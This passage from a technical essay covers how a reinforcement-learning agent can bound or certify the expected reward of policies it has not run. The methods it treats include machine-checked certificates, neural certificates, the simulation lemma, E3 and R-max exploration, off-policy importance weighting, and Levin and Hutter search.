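| There is a 90% chance that they all work with probability 0.99 and a 10% chance that they all work with probability 0.98 | The value under the agent's belief is 0.803 |
| None | The value is between 0 and 1 |

The figure of 0.803 is an average over two possible locks and is too high for the worse one. The bound from the second row holds for both.

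### Proving that a policy is good enough or the best

A lower bound shows that a policy earns at least some amount. To prove that the policy is the best available, the agent also needs an upper bound on every rival. It can get one from a bounded function $U$ that satisfies

$$U(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U(s')]$$

for every state $s$ and *every* action $a$, including those the policy never takes. Repeated substitution then shows that no policy can earn more than $U(s_0)$. If the policy's lower bound equals $U(s_0)$, the policy is optimal, and if it falls short by 0.01, the policy is within 0.01 of optimal.

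For the noisy lock, $U_k = 0.99^k$ passes every check. The correct action gives equality at each step, and the wrong action satisfies the inequality because it earns no reward. These 40 checks cover all 1,048,576 fixed action sequences and every policy that adapts to its observations.

Proving optimality takes little more computation here, but it needs much stronger premises. The lower bound of 0.818 depends on what the 20 correct actions do, and the proof of optimality also depends on what the 20 wrong actions do. Suppose the wrong action at step 7 opens a side door and immediately earns a reward of 1. Six correct actions followed by that wrong one then have a value of $0.99^6$, or about 0.941, so the claim of optimality is false, although the lower bound still holds. An agent that has never tried the wrong actions may have little reason to trust its model of them.

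Many decisions don't require a proof of optimality. If thirty years of records support an upper bound of 0.75 on the old schedule's average yield, and a certificate gives a lower bound of 0.8 for the new schedule, the agent has enough reason to switch, whether or not a third schedule would be better.

### Machine-checked certificates for finite models

Software can already find and check such certificates for models with a finite number of states. Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm, a widely used program that calculates probabilities and expected rewards in Markov decision processes. Storm and similar tools may contain bugs or make rounding errors, so they wanted an independent checker to be able to verify the results without trusting the tool.

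They proved that their certificate conditions are sound in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and used it to generate the checker's code. The checker works with exact fractions, which matters because a certificate can fail by a tiny margin. Interval iteration, one of the methods they adapted to produce certificates, repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to a lower and an upper estimate until they almost meet. With ordinary computer rounding, many of its certificates were invalid. Rounding every lower estimate down and every upper estimate up fixed many of them, as did averaging each new estimate with the previous one.

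Rewards in these models add up without discounting until the run reaches a target, and a run that never reaches one has an infinite total. This convention suits rewards that measure time or energy spent. It also reverses the difficulty with the waiting policy, because the upper bound now needs the extra distances to show that the total cannot grow forever.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested the method on 447 benchmark problems, some about expected rewards and others about the probability of reaching a target. Each run had four processor cores and a 15-minute limit. The tool had to certify lower and upper bounds that differed by at most about one part in a million. Together, two algorithms solved and certified 396 problems. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, while those with more than 10 million usually ran out of time. Producing a certificate typically took no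 more than twice as long as an exact calculation without one, and 1.5 to 4 times as long as an approximate calculation. The verified checker usually finished within 30 seconds on models with up to a million states, and it spent much of that time reading the files.

Others have verified the solving program, so that its answers need less checking. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) does this for the method of closing in from both sides. Two projects combine the approaches. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) takes the output of a fast unverified solver and runs one final step of a verified solver on it. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) verifies a whole algorithm except for one hard subproblem, whose solutions it checks with a verified checker.

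None of this establishes that the model describes the world. In Chatterjee and colleagues' system, even the translation of a model's written description into its list of states and probabilities is unverified. Size is also a severe limit. A plant with 20 gauges, each with ten possible readings, has $10^{20}$ possible states, while the largest models that Storm could usually handle had about ten million.

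### Certificates for neural-network policies

Many reinforcement learners use a neural network as their policy and act in a continuous world, where nobody can check the states one by one. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) finds that the most mature tools examine single decisions. Such a tool might prove that a robot never drives forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. That proof doesn't bound the expected reward, which depends on where a long series of decisions leads. Only three of the methods in the survey's main table cover more than one step. Proofs about many steps require known dynamics or a cautious approximation of them, and the computation they need grows quickly.

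The usual certificate for many steps is a supermartingale, a function of the state whose expected value at the next step is never higher than its current value. *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, by Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023), adapts the idea to expected reward. Its certificates satisfy the undiscounted versions of the inequalities for $W$ and $U$ above, and apply to a single policy with noisy sensors. To rule out misleading certificates like the one for the waiting policy, Zhi, Wang and colleagues assume that the task ends after a finite expected number of steps and that the function changes by a limited amount at each step.

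The certificate is a second neural network. A training program adjusts this network until it seems to satisfy the inequality, and a separate program then checks it on a grid of states. Between grid points, the check relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the network's output can change. If the check fails, training resumes with the states that failed added to the training data, and the next check uses a finer grid.

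The method's upper and lower bounds enclosed the average rewards from 200 simulated episodes per starting state. Training and checking a bound took between 546 and 1,225 units of time, presumably seconds, for one task with a two-dimensional state, and between 1,310 and 2,302 for balancing a pole on a cart, which has a four-dimensional state. Both tasks had known dynamics that were deterministic apart from the sensor noise.

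A simplification in the check limits how tight these bounds can be. For a lower bound, the check assumes that every step earns the smallest possible reward, so the bound can't exceed that reward multiplied by the expected number of steps. This doesn't loosen the bound in the standard pole-balancing task, where every step earns the same reward. But if a policy earns 1 at most steps and 0 at a few, the best lower bound the check can give is 0.

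In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) certify the probability that a policy reaches a goal without first entering an unsafe region. This probability is an expected reward if a safe arrival earns 1 and everything else earns 0. To prove that it is at least $\rho$, they look for a positive function that is at most 1 at the start, is at least $1/(1-\rho)$ in the unsafe region, and falls in expectation at every step until the goal. Because the function falls on average, the probability that it climbs as high as $1/(1-\rho)$ is at most $1-\rho$.

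For a probability of 99.9999%, the function has to rise from 1 to a million between the start and the unsafe region, which requires a very fine grid. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the function's logarithm, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14, and they calculate tighter Lipschitz constants. With both improvements, they certified 99.9999% on all four of their two-dimensional tasks, in under three minutes on average. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million by trial takes about 3 million runs without a failure.

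The times rise quickly with the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, one task reached 99.9999% in about eight minutes, while another reached 99.99% in about seven minutes but did not reach 99.9999%. In four dimensions, the method certified up to 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten attempts. A grid with 100 points along each dimension has 10,000 points in two dimensions, 100 million in four and $10^{20}$ in ten. The training program may also change the policy to make it easier to certify, so the proof may apply to a different policy from the one the agent started with.

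Some methods handle larger systems by using statistical certificates. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reports certificates for systems with at least ten dimensions, but they hold only with a chosen high probability. Other methods give "certified" bounds that still depend on trials. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) calculates its lower bound from the rewards of sampled episodes. An agent with no trials in the real environment could use that method only by sampling from a model, and would then have to assume that the model is right.

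### Detecting a false premise

A certificate may also become false once the policy is in use, for example because a machine wears out. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a robot that starts 10 units from its target and stops once it is within 1 unit. Each step takes it 0.01 forward with probability 3/4 and 0.01 backward with probability 1/4, so it advances by 0.005 on average. If each step gives a reward of −1, the function $W(x) = -200(x-1)$, where $x$ is the distance to the target, satisfies the one-step condition exactly. The robot takes 1,800 steps on average, so its expected total reward is −1,800.

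But the real ground has a slope between distances 7 and 3, where the robot slips more often. On the steepest version of the slope, the robot always slips at distance 5 and never reaches the target, yet the proof that it takes 1,800 steps on average is still valid.

Giacobbe and colleagues' monitor watches the robot and bets against the certificate. In a simple version, its wealth starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.75 after each forward step and by 1.75 after each slip. The monitor raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 20. If slips really have probability 1/4, the wealth stays the same on average, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If the robot slips half the time, the alarm typically comes after about 22 steps.

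This simple monitor would lose nearly all its wealth during the roughly 600 steps before the slope. The actual method can open new accounts as the robot moves and adjust the stakes to recent or nearby observations. An alarm is evidence that the certificate's condition has failed, but it doesn't always mean the policy will fail. On a gentle slope, for example, the robot still reaches the target but takes longer than the certificate allows.

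The monitor can start only once the policy is running, and it needs several observations to tell a false premise from bad luck, so the alarm comes too late if the first departure from the model leads into a trap.

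## Learning a model and deducing the value of untested policies

A certificate starts from a model. The agent can often build this model from trials of single steps and then use it to deduce the value of whole policies it has never run.

### Testing steps and deducing sequences

The visible lock shows how many episodes this can save. Suppose the agent initially knows only that an action at a given step always has the same effect. It must learn what each of the two actions does at each of the 20 steps, 40 facts in all. Each failed episode reveals one wrong action, so 20 failures can reveal all the wrong actions, and one more episode opens the lock. After these 21 episodes, the agent can deduce the value of all 1,048,576 sequences, although it has completed only one. If it knows from the start that exactly one action works at each step, a failure also reveals the right action, so the agent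 needs 21 episodes at worst and 11 on average.

The deduction relies on the Markov premise that an action's effect depends only on the current state. An untested sequence is then a new arrangement of tested steps. The chemical plant may violate this premise. Each stage of the new schedule might work well on its own, but a valve might stick after two hot stages in a row. If the agent's state description omits how long the valve has been hot, trials of single stages will not reveal the problem.

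Splitting policies into steps saves work because the agent can reuse the same 40 facts for a million sequences. It saves little if the agent cares about only one policy, since the agent has to run every step of that policy anyway.

### How a small error in the model grows

When actions have random outcomes, the agent can only estimate what each action does, so its model will be slightly wrong. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced the simulation lemma, which bounds the resulting error in a policy's value. The version here follows *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024).

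Take a real environment and a model with the same states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose that in every state the model's expected reward is off by at most $\varepsilon_R$, and its probabilities for the next state are off by at most $\eta$ in total variation distance. Then for every policy $\pi$ and every state $s$, the true value $V^\pi$ and the model's value $\hat V^\pi$ satisfy

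$$|V^{\pi}(s) - \hat V^{\pi}(s)| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\eta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof uses the Bellman equation. Let $\Delta$ be the largest error in value at any state. The model can misjudge the next reward, which costs at most $\varepsilon_R$. It can assign up to $\eta$ of the probability to the wrong next states, and since all values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, this costs at most $\gamma\eta/(1-\gamma)$. It can also misjudge the value of the next state, which costs at most $\gamma\Delta$. Therefore

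$$\Delta \le \varepsilon_R + \frac{\gamma\,\eta}{1-\gamma} + \gamma\Delta$$

and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma.

With a discount factor of 0.99, values can be as high as 100. If the model has the rewards exactly right but misplaces 0.1% of the probability at each step, the bound on the error is 9.9, almost a tenth of the scale. An error of 0.001 in the rewards would add only 0.1 to the bound. Transition errors matter more because a wrong transition can affect every reward that follows, not just the reward at one step.

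Lobel and Parr show that the bound is too pessimistic for long horizons. The recursion allows the model to misplace another $\eta$ of the probability at every step, even when it has nothing left to misplace. They instead track how far the two distributions over states still overlap. The overlap starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of at least $1-\eta$ per step, so after $t$ steps it is still at least $(1-\eta)^t$. With exact rewards, this gives

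$$|V^{\pi}(s) - \hat V^{\pi}(s)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\eta)}$$

No smaller bound can hold in general. The error equals the bound if the agent stays for ever in a state with reward 1 in the true environment, but in the model has a probability $\eta$ per step of dropping permanently to reward 0. The table shows both bounds for $\eta = 0.001$.

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Original bound on the error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
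|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 500 |

The same argument works for a fixed horizon. If the model of the noisy lock is off by 0.01 at each of the 20 steps, the error in a sequence's value is at most $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 0.182. The actual error in the earlier example of such a mistake was 0.15.

An agent that picks the best policy according to its model can lose up to twice the error bound, because the model may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate the value of the actual best one. At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent can lose up to 18 out of a possible return of 100.

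The lemma also requires the model to be accurate in every state. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version that requires accuracy only on average over the collected data. This version adds a second error term, which grows with the difference between the evaluated policy and the policy that collected the data. According to the survey, some methods simulate fewer than about ten steps at a time because errors compound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that no tighter analysis is available, so further improvement has to come from training models differently.

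The lemma covers the worst possible errors, and errors from random sampling usually do less harm because they partly cancel. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that can sample the next state from any state. To evaluate one policy to within $\varepsilon$, the agent needs about $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples per state, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 1 on the scale of 100, this is a million samples per state. An environment with $S$ states has about $S^2$ transition probabilities under the policy, and the agent can estimate the policy's value accurately even though it may have far too few samples to learn all of these probabilities accurately.

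### Exploring only where the deduction fails

Real agents usually can't start from any state they like. They have to travel to the states they want to test, and they need a rule for deciding which trials are worth the journey. Kearns and Singh's algorithm E3, short for Explicit Explore or Exploit, makes this decision by calculation:

1. In a state that it does not yet know well, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there, and records the reward and the next state.
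2. Once it has tried every action in that state often enough for its estimates to meet the accuracy that the simulation lemma requires, the state counts as known.
3. On reaching a known state, the agent builds a model of the known states only. A single extra state, with no reward and no way out, stands for everything unknown.
4. It calculates an exploration policy, which has the best chance of reaching the unknown within $T$ steps, and an exploitation policy, which earns the most reward in the model.
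5. If the exploration policy's chance of reaching the unknown is above a threshold, the agent runs it. Otherwise it uses the exploitation policy.

The last step is safe because of Kearns and Singh's explore or exploit lemma. Let $V^*$ be the expected reward of the best policy over $T$ steps in the real environment, and let $G$ be the largest total reward possible in any run. For any $\alpha$, either some policy that stays among the known states has an expected reward of at least $V^* - \alpha$, or some policy reaches an unknown state with probability at least $\alpha/G$.

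To see why, we can divide the best policy's runs into those that stay among the known states and those that leave. If the runs that stay contribute at least $V^* - \alpha$ to its expected reward, the agent can find an equally good policy in its model. If they contribute less, the runs that leave contribute more than $\alpha$. Each of those runs earns at most $G$, so their total probability must exceed $\alpha/G$.

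Suppose an agent at the noisy lock knows the first ten steps. Its model gives a probability of $0.99^{10}$, or 0.904, of reaching step 11, so it goes there and tests an action. An agent that acts at random would reach step 11 once in 1,024 episodes even if the lock never failed. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* considers a chain of states in which every wrong action sends the agent back to the start. It proves that E3 can quickly find a good policy there, but an agent that usually takes the action that looks best, and otherwise acts at random, cannot.

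E3 therefore runs trials only where it cannot deduce a policy's value. If it already knows a policy's steps, it can calculate the value without running the policy. It can also stop before it knows everything. If no policy has more than a tiny chance of reaching the unknown states, those states can hardly change the best expected reward. The agent then has a statistical guarantee that its policy is close to optimal, even compared with policies it has never run.

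*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) replaces the two calculations with one. Its agent starts with a model in which every action in every state earns the maximum reward and leads to an imaginary state that earns that reward forever. Once the agent has tried an action in a state enough times, it replaces the imaginary outcome with the observed one. It always follows the best policy in its current model.

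This optimism leads the agent to try whatever it has not tested. At the visible lock, it first expects the maximum reward from any action. When the action it tries at step 1 fails, it switches to the other one, reaches step 2, and again expects the maximum reward from the untested actions there.

Brafman and Tennenholtz's version of the lemma follows from two facts. First, the model's estimate of the best policy's value is never too low, because the model is accurate for known actions and assigns the highest possible reward to the rest. Second, the agent's actual reward can fall below the model's estimate only in runs that include an unknown action. The agent is therefore already earning close to the optimum if such runs are rare, and will soon learn something if they are common, though it may not know in advance which case applies. The lemma holds even when an opponent influences the outcomes,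 which is the setting Brafman and Tennenholtz wrote it for.

Because R-MAX is optimistic about untested actions, it has to try the wrong ones too. It would discover a side door to a larger reward, but it would also fall into a trap. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a state where every action but one leads somewhere much worse. No learner without prior knowledge can be expected to guess the right action the first time. They consider their results interesting mainly for environments where the agent can reach any state from any other. With discounting, Kearns and Singh guarantee a policy that is close to optimal from the state where the agent *ends up*. An agent can therefore ruin the plant first and still meet the guarantee, as with asymptotic optimality.

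### How many trials the steps require

How long both algorithms take depends on how many tries make an action known. For E3, Kearns and Singh's proof requires a number proportional to $(NTG/\varepsilon)^4$, where $N$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy of the final result. With 20 states, a horizon of 20, a maximum return of 1 and an accuracy of 0.1, that expression is $2.6 \times 10^{14}$, far more than the million episodes it would take to try every sequence. They wrote that they had made no serious attempt to reduce the bound and expected much better performance in practice. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved a sharper simulation lemma, which reduces the exponent from 4 to 3.

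Bounds like these are useful because they show how a method scales with the size of the problem. Doubling the number of steps in the lock multiplies E3's bound by 256, but it raises the number of sequences from a million to a trillion. E3's bound is polynomial in the number of states and the horizon, so for a long enough lock E3 beats any method that tries the sequences one by one.

Later work reduced the polynomial as far as it will go. Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, and $H$ the horizon. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so an episode can earn up to $H$. Chen and colleagues report that the best algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, with high probability, after about

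$$\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, leaving out a constant and logarithmic factors. If the agent wants an accuracy of one tenth of the maximum total, $\varepsilon$ is $0.1H$ and the formula becomes $100\,SAH$. The formula allows each step to have its own probabilities, so the visible lock needs only two states, "still running" and "failed". The result for 20 steps is 8,000 episodes, and for 40 steps it is 16,000. The lock itself can be solved much faster, since the formula has to cover the hardest environments of that size.

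No algorithm can beat this rate in the worst case. In the hard environments used to prove the lower bound, the agent earns 1 at every step until the run fails. At each step, most actions cause failure with probability $1/H$, and one causes it with a slightly lower probability. The agent can identify that action only by averaging out the noise, and must do so separately for each step. According to Chen and colleagues, even a simulator that can start in any state would not improve the worst-case rate.

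Earlier algorithms were proven to reach this rate only after a long initial phase. For UCB-VI, this phase lasts about $S^3AH^3$ episodes, which is $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ with 1,000 states, two actions and 20 steps. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) removed the initial phase by analysing an algorithm that updates its model of an action only when the number of tries has doubled. The agent then uses few versions of its model, which makes it easier to prove that chance errors in the data have not misled it. In the same environment, about four million episodes are now enough for an accuracy of one tenth. As of November 2026, Chen and colleagues list the corresponding problem as open for discounted environments and for those whose probabilities are the same at every step.

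A learned model can also serve several reward functions. A plant's owner might want one schedule for the highest yield, another for the lowest energy use and a third for the lowest emissions. The same model can be used for all three because the plant responds to its controls in the same way whatever the goal. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds a near-optimal policy for each of $M$ reward functions with only about $\log M$ times as many episodes as for one. The table applies the best known rates to the environment with 1,000 states, two actions and 20 steps, at an accuracy of one tenth of the maximum total reward.

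| What the agent must find | Rate | Episodes, without constants and further logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|
| A policy for one reward function | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 million |
| A policy for each of 1,000 reward functions | $SAH^3 \log M/\varepsilon^2$ | 28 million |
| A policy for any reward function that someone names later | $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 billion |

Chen and Zhang's algorithm also bounds the value of policies it does not run. In each episode it calculates an optimistic policy for every reward function but runs only one of them. It then collects fresh data with the policies it did run and uses that data to calculate cautious estimates for all the others. It multiplies the estimated future reward of an action by $n/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of fresh samples of that action, and counts no future reward if $n is too small. It gives more of the later trials to reward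 functions with a wide gap between the optimistic and cautious estimates.

An agent can use a similar gap to decide when to stop. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) describes policy certificates, which bound how far the policy for the next episode may fall short of the best policy. Steier recommends using a policy only once this bound is small enough for the purpose.

### Why hidden steps bring back the exponential cost

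All of these rates depend on the number of states, and they assume that the agent can see which state it is in. At the hidden lock it can't, so to satisfy the Markov premise it would have to treat the whole list of its actions so far as the state. There are 524,288 such lists just before the last action, and the number doubles with every extra step. The formula for the best rate then gives about two billion episodes for an accuracy of one tenth, which is more than trying every sequence would take.

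A cleverer algorithm would not help much, because each failed attempt rules out only one sequence. *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, a blog post on open problems in the field, illustrates the same difficulty with a binary tree that has a reward at only one leaf. By contrast, a learner in ordinary prediction can choose among a million candidate rules with relatively few examples, because each example tests every rule at once.

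There can also be too many visible states. The plant with 20 gauges has $10^{20}$ of them, so the agent needs an assumption that lets it apply what it learns in one state to others. Steier reports that the number of episodes needed scales as $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ when rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ known features. With ten features and 20 steps, an accuracy of one tenth takes about 40 million episodes, however many states there are. If the features are wrong, the guarantee no longer applies. Steier suggests testing them by fitting value functions to part of the data and measuring how badly those functions violate the Bellman equation on the rest. If the violations grow with the horizon, the features are inadequate.

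### Reweighting the results of other policies

Sometimes the agent cannot run its own trials but has a log of what happened under another policy. It can learn a model from the log or estimate a new policy's value directly by importance weighting, which gives more weight to the episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce.

Let $\beta$ be the policy that produced the log and $\pi$ the new policy. An episode with actions $a_1, \dots, a_m$ gets the weight

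$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{m} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})}{\beta(a_t \mid h_{<t})}$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$. The agent multiplies each episode's total reward by its weight and averages the results. The probability of a history is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's, and the environment's are the same under both policies, so they cancel. On average, the estimate therefore equals the value of $\pi$.

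The method assumes that the environment has not changed, that the agent knows the probabilities with which $\beta$ chose its actions, and that $\beta$ sometimes took each action that $\pi$ might take. It does not need a model or visible states.

Suppose the log comes from an agent that pressed buttons at random on the hidden lock. A given sequence appears about once in 1,048,576 episodes. To estimate its value, importance weighting gives the episodes that contain it a weight of 1,048,576 and all others a weight of 0. A log of 1,048,576 episodes has a 37% chance of not containing the sequence. An agent that tried every sequence once would need the same number of episodes and miss none, so importance weighting doesn't reduce the number of episodes needed.

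Importance sampling works much better when the policy being evaluated is similar to the one that generated the log. Suppose the noisy lock's operators took the correct action with probability 0.9 at each step, and so opened the lock in only about 10% of episodes. An episode that contains the whole correct sequence gets a weight of $1/0.9^{20}$, or 8.2, and the weighted average is 0.818, which is the true value of always taking the correct action. With 10,000 logged episodes, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.10 at 95% confidence, so the lower bound would typically be about 0.72 for a policy that none of the operators followed.

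A bound of this kind is a statistical certificate for an untested policy. Thomas and colleagues developed the approach in 2015 and called it high-confidence off-policy evaluation. Its main weakness is the product in the weight, which can grow exponentially with the horizon. If the same operators faced 100 steps instead of 20, the weight would be about 38,000. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the number of episodes needed grows with the square of the largest weighted reward, so the longer task would need about 21 million times as many episodes.

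### What a log has to cover

When the states are visible, a model learned from the log can avoid this product. Learning the model requires enough records of each relevant state and action, regardless of the sequence that led there. Researchers measure how well the log meets this requirement with a coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio, across states, of how often the new policy visits a state to how often that state appears in the data.

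For random data on the *visible* lock, the coefficient is 524,288, because the correct sequence always reaches step 20, while random actions reach it on average once in 524,288 episodes. A log of random actions would therefore need about half a million episodes to include a single action at the last step, whereas an agent that chooses its own trials solves the lock in 21. To solve it that quickly, the agent must both see the steps and use what it learned from one trial to choose the next.

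Methods for learning from logs respond to poor coverage with pessimism, the reverse of R-MAX's optimism. They assume that actions the log covers poorly are bad, and choose the policy with the highest cautious estimate of value. In Steier's survey, the number of samples these methods need grows polynomially with the coverage coefficient, so a large coefficient can make the guarantee useless even for a simple environment. If the coefficient is infinite, reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions. Steier advises estimating coverage before using any policy learned from a log. If coverage is poor, the agent should report a range for the policy's value and wait for more data.

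In large environments, learners usually search a set of candidate value functions. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* reports negative results for learning from logs even when the data cover the relevant states and the set contains the correct function. Known methods usually also require the set to be complete, meaning that a one-step Bellman calculation on any candidate gives a function that is also in the set. The post calls this assumption strange because adding one function to a complete set can make it incomplete. It lists as an open question whether agents that collect their own data need the same assumption.

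The chemical plant's records stop at 200 degrees, so for a schedule that runs at 210, the coverage coefficient is infinite and computing the importance weights would require dividing by zero. If a short trial is safe, the agent could run a single stage at 210 degrees for a day, add the result to its model, and deduce the expected reward for the rest of the year.

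## Searching for proofs when answers are slow to check

An agent with a model of the plant can in principle deduce the expected reward of any schedule, but it still has to search an enormous number of candidates for a good schedule and a proof of its expected reward. The most general search method tries every possible program, and how well it works depends on how long it takes to check an answer.

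### Running every program at once

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a search method for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. One example is finding the prime factors of a large number, which anyone can check by multiplying them.

Levin search runs all possible programs in parallel and checks whatever they output. A program $p$ that is $l(p)$ bits long gets a share $2^{-l(p)}$ of the computing time. These shares add up to at most 1, provided that no program is the beginning of another. Suppose $p$ takes $\text{time}_p$ steps to produce a correct answer and the check takes $\text{time}_{check}$ steps. Since $p$ gets one step in every $2^{l(p)}$, the search succeeds after at most

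$$2^{l(p)}\,(\text{time}_p + \text{time}_{check})$$

steps. A computer that can run only one program at a time can work in rounds instead. It gives each program $T \cdot 2^{-l(p)}$ steps, then doubles $T$ and starts again, which raises the bound by at most a factor of four.

The bound holds for every program $p$ that solves the problem, and nobody needs to know $p$ in advance. The factor $2^{l(p)}$ stays the same as the problem grows, so Levin search's running time grows no faster on larger numbers than that of the best factoring program. But the factor is large. If a 30-bit program needs one second, the bound is 34 years, and most useful programs are much longer. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, notes that researchers have still, with care, applied Levin search successfully to some learning problems.

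The same factor multiplies the checking time. If the plant's agent checks each proposed schedule with a single one-year run, the bound for an 8-bit program is 256 years. If it checks each schedule with the 185 runs that Hoeffding's inequality requires for an accuracy of 0.1, the bound is about 47,000 years.

### Why an action does not show its expected reward

Hutter lists reinforcement learning among the problems that cannot take the form Levin search needs. A program that controls an agent outputs an action, but the action alone doesn't show how good it is, because the expected reward also depends on what the environment and the program do afterwards. At the hidden lock, the output at step 7 is one of two buttons, and even the right button earns no reward if the program gets a later step wrong.

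The agent can replace trials with a calculation from its model, but the calculation may be too slow to serve as a check. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that the best attainable value under the universal prior is uncomputable.

When a policy is slow to test, the agent can search for the policy together with a proof that its expected reward is at least, say, 0.8. Each line of a formal proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check a proof of $l$ bits in about $l^2$ steps, no matter how long the policy would take to run.

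Levin search over such proofs would still multiply the time each check takes by a factor exponential in the length of the proof. Hutter found a way to replace most of this multiplication with a one-off addition to the total time.

### Hutter's algorithm for all well-defined problems

Hutter's algorithm, called $M$, requires a formal specification of the right output for every input $x$. The specification can be a slow program $p^*$. For an agent with a known model and a finite horizon, $x$ could be the history so far, and $p^*$ could compare every possible policy and return the best next action. $M$ searches for faster programs that provably give the same outputs. It runs three processes side by side:

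1. Process A gets 10% of the time and goes through all proofs in a formal system, in order of length. Some proofs establish that a program $p$ gives the same output as $p^*$ on every input and never takes more than $t_p(x)$ steps. Whenever A finds one, it adds $p$ and $t_p$ to a list.
2. Process B gets 10% and calculates the time bounds on the list for the actual input. It works on all of them in parallel, with a share of $2^{-l(p)-l(t_p)}$ for each pair, and records which program has the lowest bound so far.
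3. Process C gets 80% and runs the program that B currently ranks fastest, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on. Before each new run, it switches to a faster program if B has found one. When a run finishes, $M$ outputs the result and stops.

Nothing has to check the output, because A has already found a proof that covers every input. Hutter's theorem gives a bound that holds for every program $p$ with such a proof:

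$$\text{time}_M(x) \le 5\,t_p(x) + d_p\,\text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

Here $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to calculate the bound $t_p(x)$. The constants are

$$d_p = 40\cdot 2^{\,l(p)+l(t_p)}, \qquad c_p = 40\cdot 2^{\,l+1}\cdot O(l^2)$$

where $l$ is the length in bits of the proof about $p$. Neither constant depends on the input.

To derive them, we follow $p$ through the three processes. There are fewer than $2^{l+1}$ proofs of up to $l$ bits, and checking each takes on the order of $l^2$ steps. A gets a tenth of the time, so it reaches the right proof by time $10 \cdot 2^{l+1} \cdot O(l^2)$. B then takes at most another $10 \cdot 2^{l(p)+l(t_p)} \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ to calculate the bound for $p$. Let $T_B$ be the time when B finishes.

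At that moment, C may be in the middle of running a slower program. If C gets the answer from this run or the next one, $M$ stops by time $4T_B$. Otherwise C keeps doubling the run length until a run is long enough for $p$, or for a faster program found in the meantime. The first run that is long enough lasts at most $2t_p(x)$ steps, and all the earlier runs together take about as long. That makes $4t_p(x)$ steps, or $5t_p(x)$ units of total time, because C gets 80% of the time. Adding the bounds for the two cases gives the theorem, and the 40 in both constants is 4 times 10.

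For example, a program that needs exactly 1,024 steps doesn't finish in the 1,024-step run, because Hutter's rule requires it to halt in fewer steps than the run allows. It finishes in the 2,048-step run. By then, C has set aside 4,095 steps for its runs, which corresponds to 5,119 units of total time. Giving C a larger share of the time brings the factor of 5 closer to 4 but makes the constants larger.

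The theorem compares $M$ only with programs that have proofs, so it excludes a fast program if there is no proof that the program is correct. This restriction is essential because Manuel Blum proved that for some problems, there is always a faster program.

$M$'s correctness also depends on its formal system being sound. If the system could prove a false statement about a program, $M$ might run that program and output a wrong answer. If the system is sound, $M$ gives the same outputs as $p^*$, but this cannot be proved inside the system. Such a proof would also establish that the system is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out a proof of that kind. Process A could therefore never add $M$ to its list.

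### The price of a thousand-bit proof

The constant $c_p$ is enormous, even though the factor of 5 is small. A proof of 1,000 bits is 125 characters, about two lines of text, and it puts $2^{1001}$ into $c_p$. The table sets the unspecified constant in $O(l^2)$ to 1 and assumes a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second.

| Length of the proof | $c_p$ in steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | $2 \times 10^{20}$ | 4 minutes |
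| 100 bits | $10^{36}$ | 32 billion years |
| 1,000 bits | $9 \times 10^{308}$ | $3 \times 10^{283}$ years |

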